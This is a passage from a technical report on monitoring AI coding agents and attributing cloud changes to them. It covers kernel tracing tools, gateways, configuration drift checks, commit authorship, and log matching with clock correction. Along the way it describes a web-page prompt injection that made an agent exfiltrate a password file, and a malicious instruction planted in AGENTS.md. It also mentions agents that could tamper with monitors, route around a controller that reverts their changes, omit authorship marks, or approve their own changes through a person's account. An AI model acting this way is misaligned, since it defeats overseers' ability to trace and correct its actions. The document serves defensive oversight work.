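*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both what the model wrote and what the machine did. Messages between an agent and its model are encrypted on the network, but the agent's computer has to encrypt and decrypt them. AgentSight attaches to the functions that do this in common encryption libraries and copies the readable text. A second set of eBPF programs records the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. To limit the volume of data, a filter in the kernel passes on events only from the agent and its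 descendant processes.

AgentSight then uses three signals to connect the text to the actions:

- *Ancestry:* the process descends from the agent.
- *Timing:* the action follows the model's response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Matching text:* a command, filename or web address in the response also appears in the action.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

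For the open port, ancestry and matching text would both work, because the model's response contains the command that the AWS process later runs. Timing would fail because the command started about 36 seconds after the model's response, far outside the window. Any agent that waits for a person's approval will have this problem, so timing is least useful for the changes that companies supervise most closely.

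Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight with Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each three times with and without monitoring. Monitoring added 3.4% to the time for understanding a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program, an average of 2.9%. In a security test, a hidden instruction on a web page made an agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly flagged the attack. The paper doesn't report how often the method raises false alarms.

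### Changes that happen after the agent has stopped

Suppose the agent schedules a script to open the port at midnight. The system's scheduler starts the script, so the AWS command descends from the scheduler, not the agent. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that AgentSight would miss this, because it watches only the agent's descendants and the delay is far longer than its time window.

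AgentLoupe attaches a label to the activity that follows each new prompt. A process passes its label to any process it starts and to any file it writes. A program that opens or runs the file, even hours later, picks up the label. In the midnight example, the label would pass from the agent to the script, then to the process that opens the port. In a test with a scheduled attack, the tool traced an outgoing network connection to the conversation in which the agent had written the script.

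The same method can trace instructions from one session to another. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. An investigator looking only at the later one would have found an ordinary request followed by a command that nobody had asked for.

Labels can also spread too far. If many programs read a file that the agent once edited, all of them might appear to be acting for the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each new prompt a fresh label and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the tool adds false links or misses true ones, and their evidence for its accuracy comes only from these two tests.

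Agent-Warden, a narrower tool from Cui and colleagues, tracks processes and files in a similar way but doesn't read the model's messages. It can show that a process was connected to an agent but not what the engineer had asked for. This makes attribution harder, but it also means the tool doesn't collect everyone's conversations.

| Tool | What it records | How it connects actions to an agent | Added running time |
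|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model messages, processes, files and connections | Ancestry, timing and matching text | 0.4–4.9%; 1.7–4.5% when Bao and colleagues tested it |
| AgentLoupe | Model messages, processes, files and connections | Labels that pass between processes, files and connections | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and files | Labels that pass between processes and files | 0.2–3.5% |

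The figures for Agent-Warden come from different tasks, so the table doesn't prove that it is faster than AgentSight. Small differences mean little even within one test. For example, in Bao and colleagues' measurements, compiling a program took 23.00 seconds without monitoring and 22.97 seconds with a reduced version of AgentLoupe. The three papers do support the conclusion that this kind of monitoring slows an agent by single-digit percentages, which is probably acceptable for agents that change production systems.

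The tools share two other limits. The researchers ran them on Linux, which suits agents on company servers better than agents on engineers' Macs or Windows laptops. The tools also depend on an untampered kernel. Cui and colleagues state this assumption, and an agent with full administrator rights could break it.

### Gateways

A gateway is a program that passes an agent's calls to models or tools. It can keep a record outside the agent's process, so the agent's software can't leave out a call that went through the gateway. A gateway in front of the tools records the operation the agent requested and the response, but usually not the conversation. A gateway in front of the model records the conversation and the tool calls the model generated, but not whether the agent's software carried them out.

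Gateways cover only the traffic that companies route through them. A tool gateway would record the request to open the port if the agent sent it through MCP, but would miss a shell command, which would go directly from the laptop to AWS. To prevent this, a company would have to block connections from the agent's machine to AWS that bypass the gateway, which is practical on a locked-down server but disruptive on an engineer's laptop.

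A badly configured gateway can also split the agent's trace. tianpan.co's *The traceparent header your gateway dropped between LLM call and tool execution* (2026), a personal blog post, describes gateways that fail to pass on the trace's identifiers, so the model call appears in one trace and the tool call in another. The post suggests counting the spans without a parent in each agent session. A healthy run should have one for each turn of the conversation, and four or more means that several links are broken.

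### What each source can see

Kernel capture is most informative for shell commands, where AWS's agent marks are weakest. It records the whole command and the agent that started it. When an agent sends a request through AWS's MCP server instead, AWS marks the request, but kernel capture may show only an encrypted connection from the proxy program.

| Route | Agent's own trace, with arguments turned on | Process and file records from the agent's machine |
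|---|---|---|
| MCP server run by AWS | The requested operation, port and address range | A connection to AWS, but not the operation |
| Shell command | The command, unless a script hides it | The command and its chain of parents |
| Pull request | The edit and the pull request | The edited file and the programs used to send it |
| Triggered function | The call that started the function | The command that started the function, if the agent used one |

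In the last two rows, neither source records the port opening, because that change happens on another machine. A company can monitor a pipeline on its own servers, but it can't install a kernel monitor on the machines where AWS runs Lambda functions.

On the engineer's laptop, each source can also record something the other misses. If the agent runs a Python script that opens the port, the process records may contain only "python fix.py", with no port number. The agent's trace may still contain the text of the script, because the model wrote it in an earlier step. If the agent's telemetry was off, the process records still show that the script's process descended from the agent's. Together, the two records can identify the agent, the change and the instruction behind it.

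Neither kind of record helps much when another company hosts the agent, because the customer can't watch the host's kernel and has to rely on whatever session log the host provides. Azure SRE Agent's log is detailed and is stored in the customer's own account. If a host exports nothing, the customer has only the platform's audit log and any mark or identity it contains.

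## Comparing the running configuration with the approved one

An agent can clear every variable that identifies it and work through a shell that adds no mark, but a port it opened stays open. A company can therefore find the change without the agent's help. It keeps an approved description of the system, compares it with the actual settings and reports any differences, which engineers call drift.

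Running configurations often drift from the approved ones even without agents. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on drift detection, lists manual hotfixes, automatic scaling and emergency repairs among the causes, along with setup faults that silently leave a resource with wrong settings. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), which draws on interviews with a major cloud provider, adds that engineers bypass the approved files when they experiment, because running one command is quicker than writing and deploying code for every attempt. An agent troubleshooting a connection has the same reason to change settings directly through the control plane.

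### Terraform, Argo CD, AWS Config and file monitoring

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, creates cloud resources from text files that describe them. It records the resources it manages and their last known settings in a state file. The configuration of a firewall managed by Terraform therefore exists in three versions: the approved text, the state file and the live rules.

HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* is a tutorial that uses the same AWS command as the agent in the database example, but for port 8080. It then looks for the change with `terraform plan -refresh-only`, which lists how the live settings differ from the state file and changes nothing in the cloud. For port 5432, the important part of the output might look like this:

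```
~ resource "aws_security_group" "database" {
    ~ ingress = [
        + {
            + from_port   = 5432
            + to_port     = 5432
            + protocol    = "tcp"
            + cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
          },
      ]
  }
```

An ordinary `terraform plan` also compares the live rules with the approved text. If the text lists all of the group's rules in one block, the plan would propose removing the new rule. If the text describes each rule as a separate resource, the plan may propose no change, because no resource in the text corresponds to the new rule.

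HashiCorp's tutorial puts a rule for port 8080 in a new security group that Terraform has never recorded, then attaches that group to a server. Terraform reports that the server's security group has changed, but port 8080 doesn't appear in the output.

Someone can also accept the live settings into the state file. After that, a refresh-only check finds no difference, but an ordinary plan still proposes undoing the change because the approved configuration is the same as before. A company that checks only against the state file could therefore miss an open port that someone accepted carelessly.

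Terraform compares the running configuration with the approved one only when a person or program runs it. HCP Terraform, the hosted version, can do this on a schedule. In an example from HashiCorp's documentation, the next check runs 24 hours after the last check or deployment, whichever came later.

Argo CD does a similar job for Kubernetes. It is a GitOps controller, a program that continuously keeps a cluster in line with files in a Git repository. According to its documentation, it checks those files for changes every two to three minutes by default. Operators can turn on the selfHeal setting, which makes the controller restore the approved settings when someone changes the cluster directly. By default, it waits five seconds before trying again.

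AWS Config records configuration settings and keeps the earlier values missing from CloudTrail. Customers can write rules for it, such as one that forbids any security group from opening port 5432 to every address, instead of providing a full description of the system. AWS's *Recording Frequency* describes two modes. Continuous recording adds a record whenever a setting changes. Daily recording adds one record of the latest state, only if it differs from the previous record.

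None of this covers much of what happens inside a server. For example, Terraform doesn't detect software that someone installs on a virtual machine, according to HashiCorp's *detecting and managing drift with terraform*. File integrity monitoring fills part of the gap. The tool computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the approved version of each important file and later computes the hash of the current version. Any edit to the file changes the hash.

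PostgreSQL reads a file called pg_hba.conf to decide which addresses may log in. If an agent edits the file to widen access, the file's hash changes but the cloud firewall's rules don't. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the company also needs a copy of the approved file. Hashing doesn't work for permissions that an agent grants inside the database, because the files that store them change during normal use.

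### How long a change goes unnoticed

A periodic check reads the settings at one moment, so it misses any change that is made and reversed between checks. Suppose checks run every T minutes and a change is equally likely to start at any point in the interval. If the change stays in place, the wait until the next check ranges from 0 to T minutes and averages T/2.

Suppose checks run every T minutes and someone undoes a change after d minutes, where d is less than T. A check detects the change only if it started during the d minutes before that check, so the probability of detection is d/T. If an agent opens port 5432, tests the connection and closes the port six minutes later, an hourly check has a 6/60, or one in ten, chance of detecting the change.

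| Time between checks | Average wait for a lasting change | Chance of seeing a 6-minute change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 100% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 10% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.4% |

Hourly checks are more likely to catch a change that the agent repeats. If the agent opens the port for six minutes on seven unrelated occasions, the checks have a 52% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁷). But the formula fails when changes and checks run on the same schedule. If the check runs on the hour and the agent's job starts a minute later, the check will always miss a six-minute change. Randomizing the check times prevents this.

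AWS Config's daily mode has a similar weakness. A port that is open from 14:27 to 18:00 leaves no record if the old settings have been restored by the time AWS Config records the day's state.

Event-driven recorders can catch short-lived changes without relying on luck. AWS describes continuous recording as capturing every change as it occurs, so a six-minute opening should leave two records, one with the rule and one without it. A recorder may still combine changes that follow each other very closely, and it records only the resource types the customer has selected. Its detection delay depends on how quickly it processes a change, not on T.

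### What a difference leaves out

Terraform's output lists the attributes that changed but not who or what changed them, or when. The last two checks narrow down the time. If the firewall matched its description at 14:00 and differed at 15:00, an investigator has one hour of CloudTrail records to search for the request that changed it. To find the actor, the investigator has to match the difference to one of those records.

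A comparison also misses settings that the approved configuration doesn't cover. If an agent creates a second database server and opens its port, a Terraform check reports nothing, because neither the server nor its firewall is in that configuration. A recorder that lists every resource in the account would catch this.

The comparison can also return too many differences. Automatic scaling and temporary debugging produce drift every day, and a port opened by an agent appears in the same list as those changes. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* warns that people without direct knowledge of the operation may struggle to tell temporary resources from ones that belong in the approved files.

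### Automatic correction

Restoring the approved settings immediately can shorten an exposure from hours to seconds, but it can also remove the evidence. After Argo CD deletes an unapproved network rule, the cluster matches the approved configuration again. If the company logs Kubernetes requests only at the Metadata level, it may have no record of which addresses the rule admitted. Saving a copy of the live settings before each correction avoids this.

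Some unapproved changes are repairs. If an engineer raises a program's memory limit at 3 a.m. to stop it crashing, Argo CD's selfHeal can lower the limit again within seconds, and the crashes resume. Argo CD doesn't allow a rollback to an earlier version while automatic synchronization is on, so the engineer has to turn synchronization off or edit the files in the middle of an outage. HashiCorp warns that Terraform may unintentionally destroy or recreate resources when it tries to reconcile the live system with the files. A reasonable compromise seems to be to correct only a few dangerous settings automatically, such as firewall rules that admit every address, and to only report the rest.

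If the controller keeps reverting an agent's fix, the agent may repeat the command. It may also find the repository that the controller reads and make the change there, and the controller will then apply it.

### When the agent edits the approved description

Drift is hardest to detect when the agent changes the approved configuration itself. For example, the agent adds database port 5432 to the approved firewall file, someone merges the pull request, and the pipeline opens the port. The live firewall now matches the approved file, so comparing the two shows no difference. A separate rule against open database ports would still catch the change, because the rule doesn't come from the file the agent edited.

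To attribute the change, an investigator starts from the pipeline's record, which normally identifies the commit it applied. A commit is a saved set of edits with a message and an author. This one might look as follows:

```
commit 4be91d7
Author: Engineer <engineer@example.com>
Date:   Thu Nov 12 14:05:31 2026 +0000

    Allow reporting tool to reach production database

    Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
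```

| Record | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author name | The name in the Git settings at the time of the commit | Anyone can enter any name, and an agent on a laptop usually has the engineer's |
| Co-author line | Someone or something put the agent's name in the message | Users can turn it off, and merging can drop it |
| Signature | Someone or something with access to a private key signed these exact edits | An agent that can use the engineer's key signs as the engineer |
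| Approval | An account approved a particular version | An agent may have used the account |
| Pipeline run | The pipeline applied this commit at this time | It doesn't show who wrote the edit |

How an agent's work is labeled depends on the agent and the user's settings. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), some agents add themselves as co-authors, a few appear as the author, others add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", and some leave no sign. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor, another coding agent, lets them turn it off. In Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases.

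A co-author line can also disappear by accident. Many teams "squash" a pull request, which combines its commits into one. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that whether the co-author lines survive depends on how the team writes the new commit message. Squashing also discards the original signatures. When GitHub performs the merge, it signs the new commit with its own key, which proves that the merge took place on GitHub but is little evidence of who wrote the firewall rule.

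Signing is strongest when the key is stored on a device that someone has to touch. The signature then suggests that a person was present, but not that they read the edit.

### How often authorship is disclosed

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) provides the most relevant figures because it covers only infrastructure files. It classifies 349,156 pull requests that people, agents and ordinary bots opened on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026. Disclosed agents, which used their own account or left a signature on the pull request, accounted for 3.1%. Another 8.0% came from "silent" agents, whose traces appeared only in the commits. An investigator who checked only the pull requests would miss about 72% of the agent work in that data.

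Agents opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests per month before May 2025, but 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. Nearly all the recent growth came from silent agents. These counts are lower bounds, because Barrak and colleagues had to count as human any pull request whose agent left no trace.

Contributors may have a reason not to disclose that they used an agent. Projects merged disclosed agents' pull requests 8.4 percentage points less often than people's for the same type of change in the same repository. Barrak and colleagues suggest that visible agent authorship may attract closer scrutiny, but also that disclosed agents may work with less supervision.

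Asking for disclosure seems to have a limited effect. The Terraform project asks anyone who submits a pull request using a language model to say so in the title, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which request disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of 2026 pull requests included a disclosure. The median among eleven quantum-computing projects, three of which request disclosure, was 0.43%. Nobody knows the true rate of AI use in either group, so we can't tell from these figures how many contributors ignored the request.

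Even when developers disclose that they used AI, its role can be unclear. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) analyzed 14,300 commits and found that most developers acknowledged AI tools in some way but very few credited them with writing code. A commit message that mentions Claude could mean that Claude wrote the firewall rule or corrected the spelling of a comment.

Private companies can have the same problem. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied 786 merged pull requests at a financial startup where Manji is technical lead. Of these, 229 carried an explicit agent marker. Another 428 came from Manji's account with no marker. Manji could check 342 of those against saved transcripts, which showed that an agent session had opened 330 of them. Claude Code deletes such transcripts after about 30 days, so a later investigation might have found only Manji's name.

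### Recognizing an unmarked commit

Researchers have tried to identify coding agents by their style. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) told five agents apart with an F1 score of 0.972, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of cases found. But every pull request in that test came from an agent. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) later separated agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 of 0.89, using equal numbers from agents and people and removing explicit markers. Descriptions and commit messages were the most useful evidence, and using code alone gave an F1 of only 0.65.

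Testing a detector on equal numbers of commits from agents and people overstates how well it would work in most repositories, where people make many more commits than agents. Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of them by agents. The most precise detector found half of the agents' commits, but only 33% of the commits it flagged came from agents. Out of 1,000 commits, it would flag about 88, including 29 from agents and 59 from people, and miss another 30 from agents.

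Precision rises as agents become more common. Barrak and colleagues found a 23% agent share for infrastructure pull requests in May 2026. At that share, with the same error rates, about 70% of the flags would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because detectors work poorly on agents they weren't trained on. A detector that Horikawa and colleagues trained without Claude Code caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

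Most of the signal a detector uses comes from the length of the commit message. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. An engineer who shortens the message removes much of the evidence, and a five-line firewall rule leaves little else to examine. A detector can help a team choose which commits to look at first, but it can't establish that an agent opened the port. Horikawa and colleagues advise toolmakers to record authorship when the agent makes the commit, in signed data that survives edits and squashing.

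### Whether anyone reviewed the edit

Review is the main safeguard for changes made through pull requests, but agents' changes often merge without it. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines merged pull requests in which agents changed both a program and its infrastructure. Between 43.1% and 56.2% had no external review, and these merged in a median of under 31 minutes. The data come from public projects in June and July 2025, so they are weak evidence about companies that require review today.

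A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person reviewed the change. People and agents at Manji's startup had sometimes bypassed the approval rule, but from October 3 all 263 merges into the main branch followed it, excluding those from an automatic update bot. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also carried an agent marker. GitHub listed one person as the author and another as the approver, though agents may have both written and approved the change.

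Manji notes that a person may still have made some of those decisions, because Manji had made some approval decisions personally and left others to the agents, without recording which. The case covers one small company, whose technical lead investigated his or her own practices, but the weakness exists wherever an agent can use a reviewer's login.

Agents' use of human credentials also limits more formal schemes. Manji cites in-toto, which attests who performed each step in producing software, and a draft of SLSA, a supply-chain standard, that would require two trusted people to agree to a change. If an agent uses one of those people's credentials, the attestation will name the person. Manji proposes giving agents separate identities and counting only approvals from a list of human code owners. An approval of the port 5432 edit would then be good evidence that a second person had accepted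 it, provided no agent could use that person's account.

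## Matching records to decide who made a change

To find out what opened port 5432, an investigator has to link the new firewall rule to a request in the audit log, and then link that request to the agent, person or ordinary program that sent it. Records are easy to link when they share an identifier unique to one request. Otherwise, the investigator has to rely on similar times and commands, which is riskier because an engineer and an agent can run nearly the same command on the same laptop within minutes of each other.

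### The procedure

1. Write down the changed resource and its new setting. Here they are the security group sg-0f3a9c71d2be45680 and a rule that admits every address to port 5432.
2. Find the audit event. Search for successful requests that name the security group and whose parameters would produce the new rule.
3. Read the principal. If it is a pipeline or a function, find the commit or call that started it and continue from that record.
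4. Look for an agent mark or an agent's own identity. If the platform wrote it into the record, stop searching.
5. Look for an identifier that also appears in an agent's records, such as a session ID or request ID.
6. If no identifier matches, search the agent's trace and the machine's process records for a command with the same parameters at about the same time. Accept a match only if exactly one candidate remains.
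7. Grade the result, and list any record that should exist but doesn't.

According to AWS, the AWS Config timeline for a resource links a change to the matching CloudTrail audit event if the event is less than 90 days old. For older changes, a company has to search its own stored logs. AWS gives a sample query that returns every event with "SecurityGroup" in its name and the group's ID in its parameters. The query would miss an agent that exposed the database by attaching a more permissive group to the server, because the operations that do this have names such as ModifyNetworkInterfaceAttribute.

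*Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that similarly works backward through records, but to find the people responsible for a cloud resource rather than the sender of one request. If a pipeline created the resource, the system traces the pipeline's run to the commit or ticket behind it and treats the people on those records as candidates. Language models search the records, but fixed rules calculate the confidence.

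On 100 AWS resources at one organization, the system had a recall of 92.1% (the share of owners it found) and a precision of 86.6% (the share of its answers that were right). Both measures gave more weight to closer ties to the resource. Claude Code, with access to the same organization's systems but no preparation, had a recall of 54.8% and a precision of 77.4%. Nobody had a list of the true owners, so Gilat and colleagues, who work for a security company, scored both systems against the verified candidates that the two had found between them, which means that an owner both missed would not have lowered either score.

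### Identifiers that link records

For the open port, the new firewall rule's own identifier may be the best one to match. An agent that saves the AWS program's output has a copy of this identifier, and the live firewall lists it too. A match links the tool call to this exact rule even if the laptop's clock is wrong. The identifier must appear in the reply to the command that created the rule, because an agent that only listed the rules would also have a copy.

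CloudTrail also records a request ID for most events. AWS returns this ID to the caller, but the AWS CLI doesn't normally print it, so an agent's trace will usually lack it.

Some agents keep records that are easy to match. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that writes both a transcript and a log. Each tool call has an ID that appears in both files. If a call is in the log but not in the transcript, someone or something may have altered the transcript. OpenClaw can also start sub-agents, and a sub-agent's transcript labels its parent's instructions as messages from the "user". An investigator who read only that transcript could mistake an agent's instruction for a person's.

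Changed tool names and reused process numbers can cause matching errors. AWS notes that CloudTrail drops a prefix from the names of MCP tools, so `aws___retrieve_skill` in the agent's records becomes `retrieve_skill` in the audit log. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so a number alone could link a command to a program that ended hours earlier. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a tool that finds unapproved agents on company computers, includes a check for this. One way to check is to compare start times as well as process numbers.

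An identifier can also distinguish people who share a role. In one of AWS's agent products, everyone who uses the web application works under the same role, but AWS records each user's identifier in the session's sourceIdentity field.

Records can also expire before anyone tries to match them. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports that GitHub keeps Git events, including code uploads, in its audit log for only seven days. If a pull request waits eight days for approval, the event for the agent's upload may be gone before the port opens. A company that wants to match these events has to copy them elsewhere within the week.

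### Grading the result

An attribution is more useful if it comes with a grade that tells the reader how the investigator reached it.

| Grade | What it requires | Example for port 5432 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the platform | The platform wrote the agent's mark or identity into the record of the change | The MCP server's name is in invokedBy |
| Joined by identifier | The change and an agent's record share an ID that belongs to one request or one run | The reply in the agent's trace contains the new rule's ID |
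| Inferred | Exactly one candidate fits the time and the parameters | The agent ran a command with the same group, port and address range two seconds earlier |
| Unknown | No candidate fits, several fit, or a necessary record is missing | The engineer and the agent both ran a matching command |

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) uses a comparable scale when linking agents' records to operating-system records. A finding that depends on several links gets the grade of the weakest one. Suppose an agent calls a function through AWS's MCP server and the function opens the port. AWS's records identify the function that made the change and mark the agent's call. But if several callers started the function in the same minute, only the timing suggests which call led to the open port. The attribution to the agent is therefore inferred, even though the agent's call and the function's change are both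 stated in AWS's records.

The engineer's authorization needs a separate grade, because the platform's records may show that an agent opened the port even when nobody knows whether the engineer approved the rule.

*The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026), by the consultancy Security Risk Advisors, proposes scores from 0 to 100, based on process and file records from employees' computers. An action by the agent's own process scores 90 or more. An action by an ordinary program scores 50 to 79 if the program used a file that the agent had recently touched, in the same user session and soon afterward. That range would include both an engineer who ran a firewall command from a file the agent had written and one who opened the file for some other reason. The consultancy reports no test of how often a score of 70 is right, so an investigator shouldn't read it as a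 70% probability. Grades are less precise than scores, but anyone with the records can check them.

### The open port with a wrong clock

Suppose the agent opened the port with a shell command, its trace includes commands but not their results, and the laptop's clock runs 90 seconds fast. The investigator has these records from AWS Config, CloudTrail and the agent:

```
AWS Config (AWS's clock)
14:29:08       sg-0f3a9c71d2be45680 admits 0.0.0.0/0 to port 5432

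CloudTrail (AWS's clock), principal Developer/engineer
14:26:59       DescribeSecurityGroups
14:27:45       AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress
               sg-0f3a9c71d2be45680, tcp 5432, 0.0.0.0/0

Agent's trace (laptop's clock)
14:28:27.480   aws ec2 describe-security-groups ...
               ended 14:28:29.380
14:29:13.905   aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress ...
               sg-0f3a9c71d2be45680, tcp 5432, 0.0.0.0/0
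               ended 14:29:15.505
```

AWS Config records when it captured the new setting, not when the port opened, so the investigator uses CloudTrail's time. The agent's command then appears to start 89 seconds after AWS carried it out. A program that accepted only matches within three seconds would find nothing. Widening the limit to two minutes would find the command, but would also match more unrelated commands.

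A better solution is to measure the clock error using another request. The agent listed the firewall's rules before changing them, and both CloudTrail and the trace recorded the listing. CloudTrail's times are precise only to the second, so we know only that AWS completed the listing between 14:26:59 and 14:27:00. By the laptop's clock, AWS completed it between 14:28:27.480 and 14:28:29.380. The laptop's clock is therefore between 87.5 and 90.4 seconds ahead of AWS's.

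Adding that range to CloudTrail's time for the firewall change gives a window from 14:29:12.5 to 14:29:16.4 on the laptop's clock. The agent's command falls inside this window and has the same group, port and address range as the change. If no other command fits, the investigator can attribute the change to the agent with the grade "inferred". Process records could show that the agent started the command, but the link from the command to the audit event would still depend on matching the time and parameters. A saved copy of AWS's reply would raise the grade to "joined by identifier".

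The correction depends on pairing two records of the same event. If the engineer had also listed the rules that afternoon, the investigator might have paired the wrong listings. Checking several pairs guards against this, because the same clock error should fit them all unless the laptop reset its clock in between.

### The open port with a missing record

Now suppose the trace ends after the agent's first command because the tracing software failed. Every five seconds, the laptop's process monitor checks which programs are running, so it had about a one-in-three chance of recording a command that lasted 1.6 seconds, and it missed this one. It did record a firewall command that the engineer typed in another window at 14:29:02 by the laptop's clock. That command took its settings from a file the engineer has since deleted, so nobody can tell from the process record which port the command opened.

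A matching program that searched the surrounding 30 seconds would find one firewall command and attribute the change to the engineer. Wong and Chen deliberately produced the same kind of error. Their matching program correctly selected none when given several plausible processes, but when they removed the true process and left one plausible but wrong one, the program could link the command to it. They argue that a false attribution can do more harm than recording the source as unknown, because it blames one agent for what another did.

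The investigator can catch the error by checking that every firewall command on the laptop has an audit event and that every audit event under the role has a command. CloudTrail contains two successful firewall changes by Developer/engineer, one at 14:27:33 that opened port 443 on another group and one at 14:27:45 that opened port 5432. The laptop has only one command, so at least one record is missing. After the clock correction, the engineer's command started between 14:27:31.6 and 14:27:34.5, which fits the port 443 change and is too early for the port 5432 change.

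That rules out the engineer's command but doesn't show that the agent opened the port. The agent had listed this firewall's rules 46 seconds before the port opened, which is a good reason to suspect it, but no surviving record connects it to the request. The investigator should grade the attribution "unknown" and note that the agent's trace is missing after its first command.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case about an agent that sends email. Separate writers produce the agent's log, an authorization server's log of approvals and a mail gateway's log. For one email, the agent's log lacks the identifier that should link the records, and the authorization server has lost its log for that hour. Zhao classifies the case as undecidable rather than as a violation, because someone may have approved the email even though no record of approval survives. In another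 instance, the gateway's log shows four emails and the agent's log shows three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth.

### How often a time match is a coincidence

The risk of a chance match increases with how often the same principal makes similar changes and with the width of the time window the investigator searches. Let λ be the average number of similar but unrelated changes per minute, and w the width of the window in minutes. If these changes occur at random and independently, the window contains λw of them on average. The probability that it contains none is e^(−λw), so the probability of at least one chance match is 1 − e^(−λw).

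If similar changes occur once every five minutes on average, λ is 0.2 per minute. A two-minute window then contains at least one chance match with probability 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

| Similar changes per minute | 3-second window | 30-second window | 2-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 63% | 98% |

A chance match can lead to a wrong answer when the true record is missing and no other record matches. If the true record is also there, the investigator sees two candidates and grades the result "unknown".

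If 10% of the true records are missing and λ is 0.2, the procedure with a two-minute window would find the right record for about 60% of changes, find the wrong one for about 3%, and return "unknown" for the other 37%. With a three-second window, those figures would be 89%, 0.1% and 11%. The narrower window is better on all three, but only if the clocks agree to within three seconds or someone has corrected them.

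Comparing parameters helps because it lowers λ. If only one in 50 of the role's changes involves the same group and port, λ falls from 0.2 to 0.004, and the chance of a coincidental match is below 1% even in a two-minute window.

When agents work in bursts, the formula underestimates the chance that a window contains an unrelated change. A role that makes 12 similar changes in an hour has an average λ of 0.2 per minute. If an agent makes all 12 within three minutes, λ rises to 4 per minute for that period, and a 30-second window has an 86% chance of containing an unrelated change. Investigators should therefore calculate λ from the minutes around the change, not from the daily average.

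Wong and Chen keep their window short by ending it after three seconds, at the agent's next command, or at the first record that the command succeeded or failed, whichever comes first. This works well for linking a command to a process on the same machine, where both records use the same clock. Matching a command to a cloud platform's log also has to allow for clock error and network delay.

### Recognizing an agent by its behavior

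Even when no identifier or command matches, an investigator may notice that the changes came unusually fast or that the sender responded oddly to errors. Researchers have tested several such signals, mostly in settings quite different from a cloud audit log.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that the useful signal for detecting agents in a web browser was missing mouse movement. The program that controlled the browser didn't generate the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse does. The researchers had expected pace to distinguish the agents, since an agent pauses while its model works and then acts quickly, but thinking time had little to do with the result. Three detectors that sorted visitors into humans and bots let 30% to 39% of the agent sessions pass as human. When the researchers added a separate category for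 agents, the detectors caught every agent session.

Whoever runs AWS's web console might be able to identify an agent that opened a port there by its mouse movements, but CloudTrail doesn't record them. All the agent sessions also came from one model, Claude, using one browser-control program. An update to that program could remove the signal.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the regularity of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to separate agents that acted alone from agents that people were prompting. The site shut down for 44 hours, after which people had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of posting agents overall. This supports treating irregular timing as a sign of human involvement. But measuring regularity requires a long series of actions, and the agent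 in the firewall example changed only one rule.

Command style has the same limitation. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the order in which ten coding agents searched, read, edited and tested code. This order identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were easy to confuse, and a model trained on another model's work shared some of that model's patterns. The agents averaged between 13 and 65 steps per task, whereas the repair agent ran only two commands. The comparison included no people, so it can help show which agent did the work but not whether an agent did it.

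Errors may be more revealing because an agent has to choose how to recover. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) gives coding agents small tasks, including one in which a program fails to run, and uses their responses to check which model is behind the tool. An investigator can't set a task after the port has opened, but the audit log may happen to record a similar failure. Three variations of a refused request within a few seconds would suggest an agent, since a script with automatic retries would be more likely to repeat the same request.

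These results go out of date quickly. When Ghaleb trained the AgenTag detector on older pull requests and tested it on newer ones, within a span of about seven months, its average score across the five agents fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Its score for one agent, Devin, fell from about 0.88 to 0.71. Operators can change an agent's habits even faster. On Moltbook, operators of fake accounts switched from posting at 12-second intervals to sending batches of posts in under a second, so a rule that looked for the 12-second interval would have missed the new pattern.

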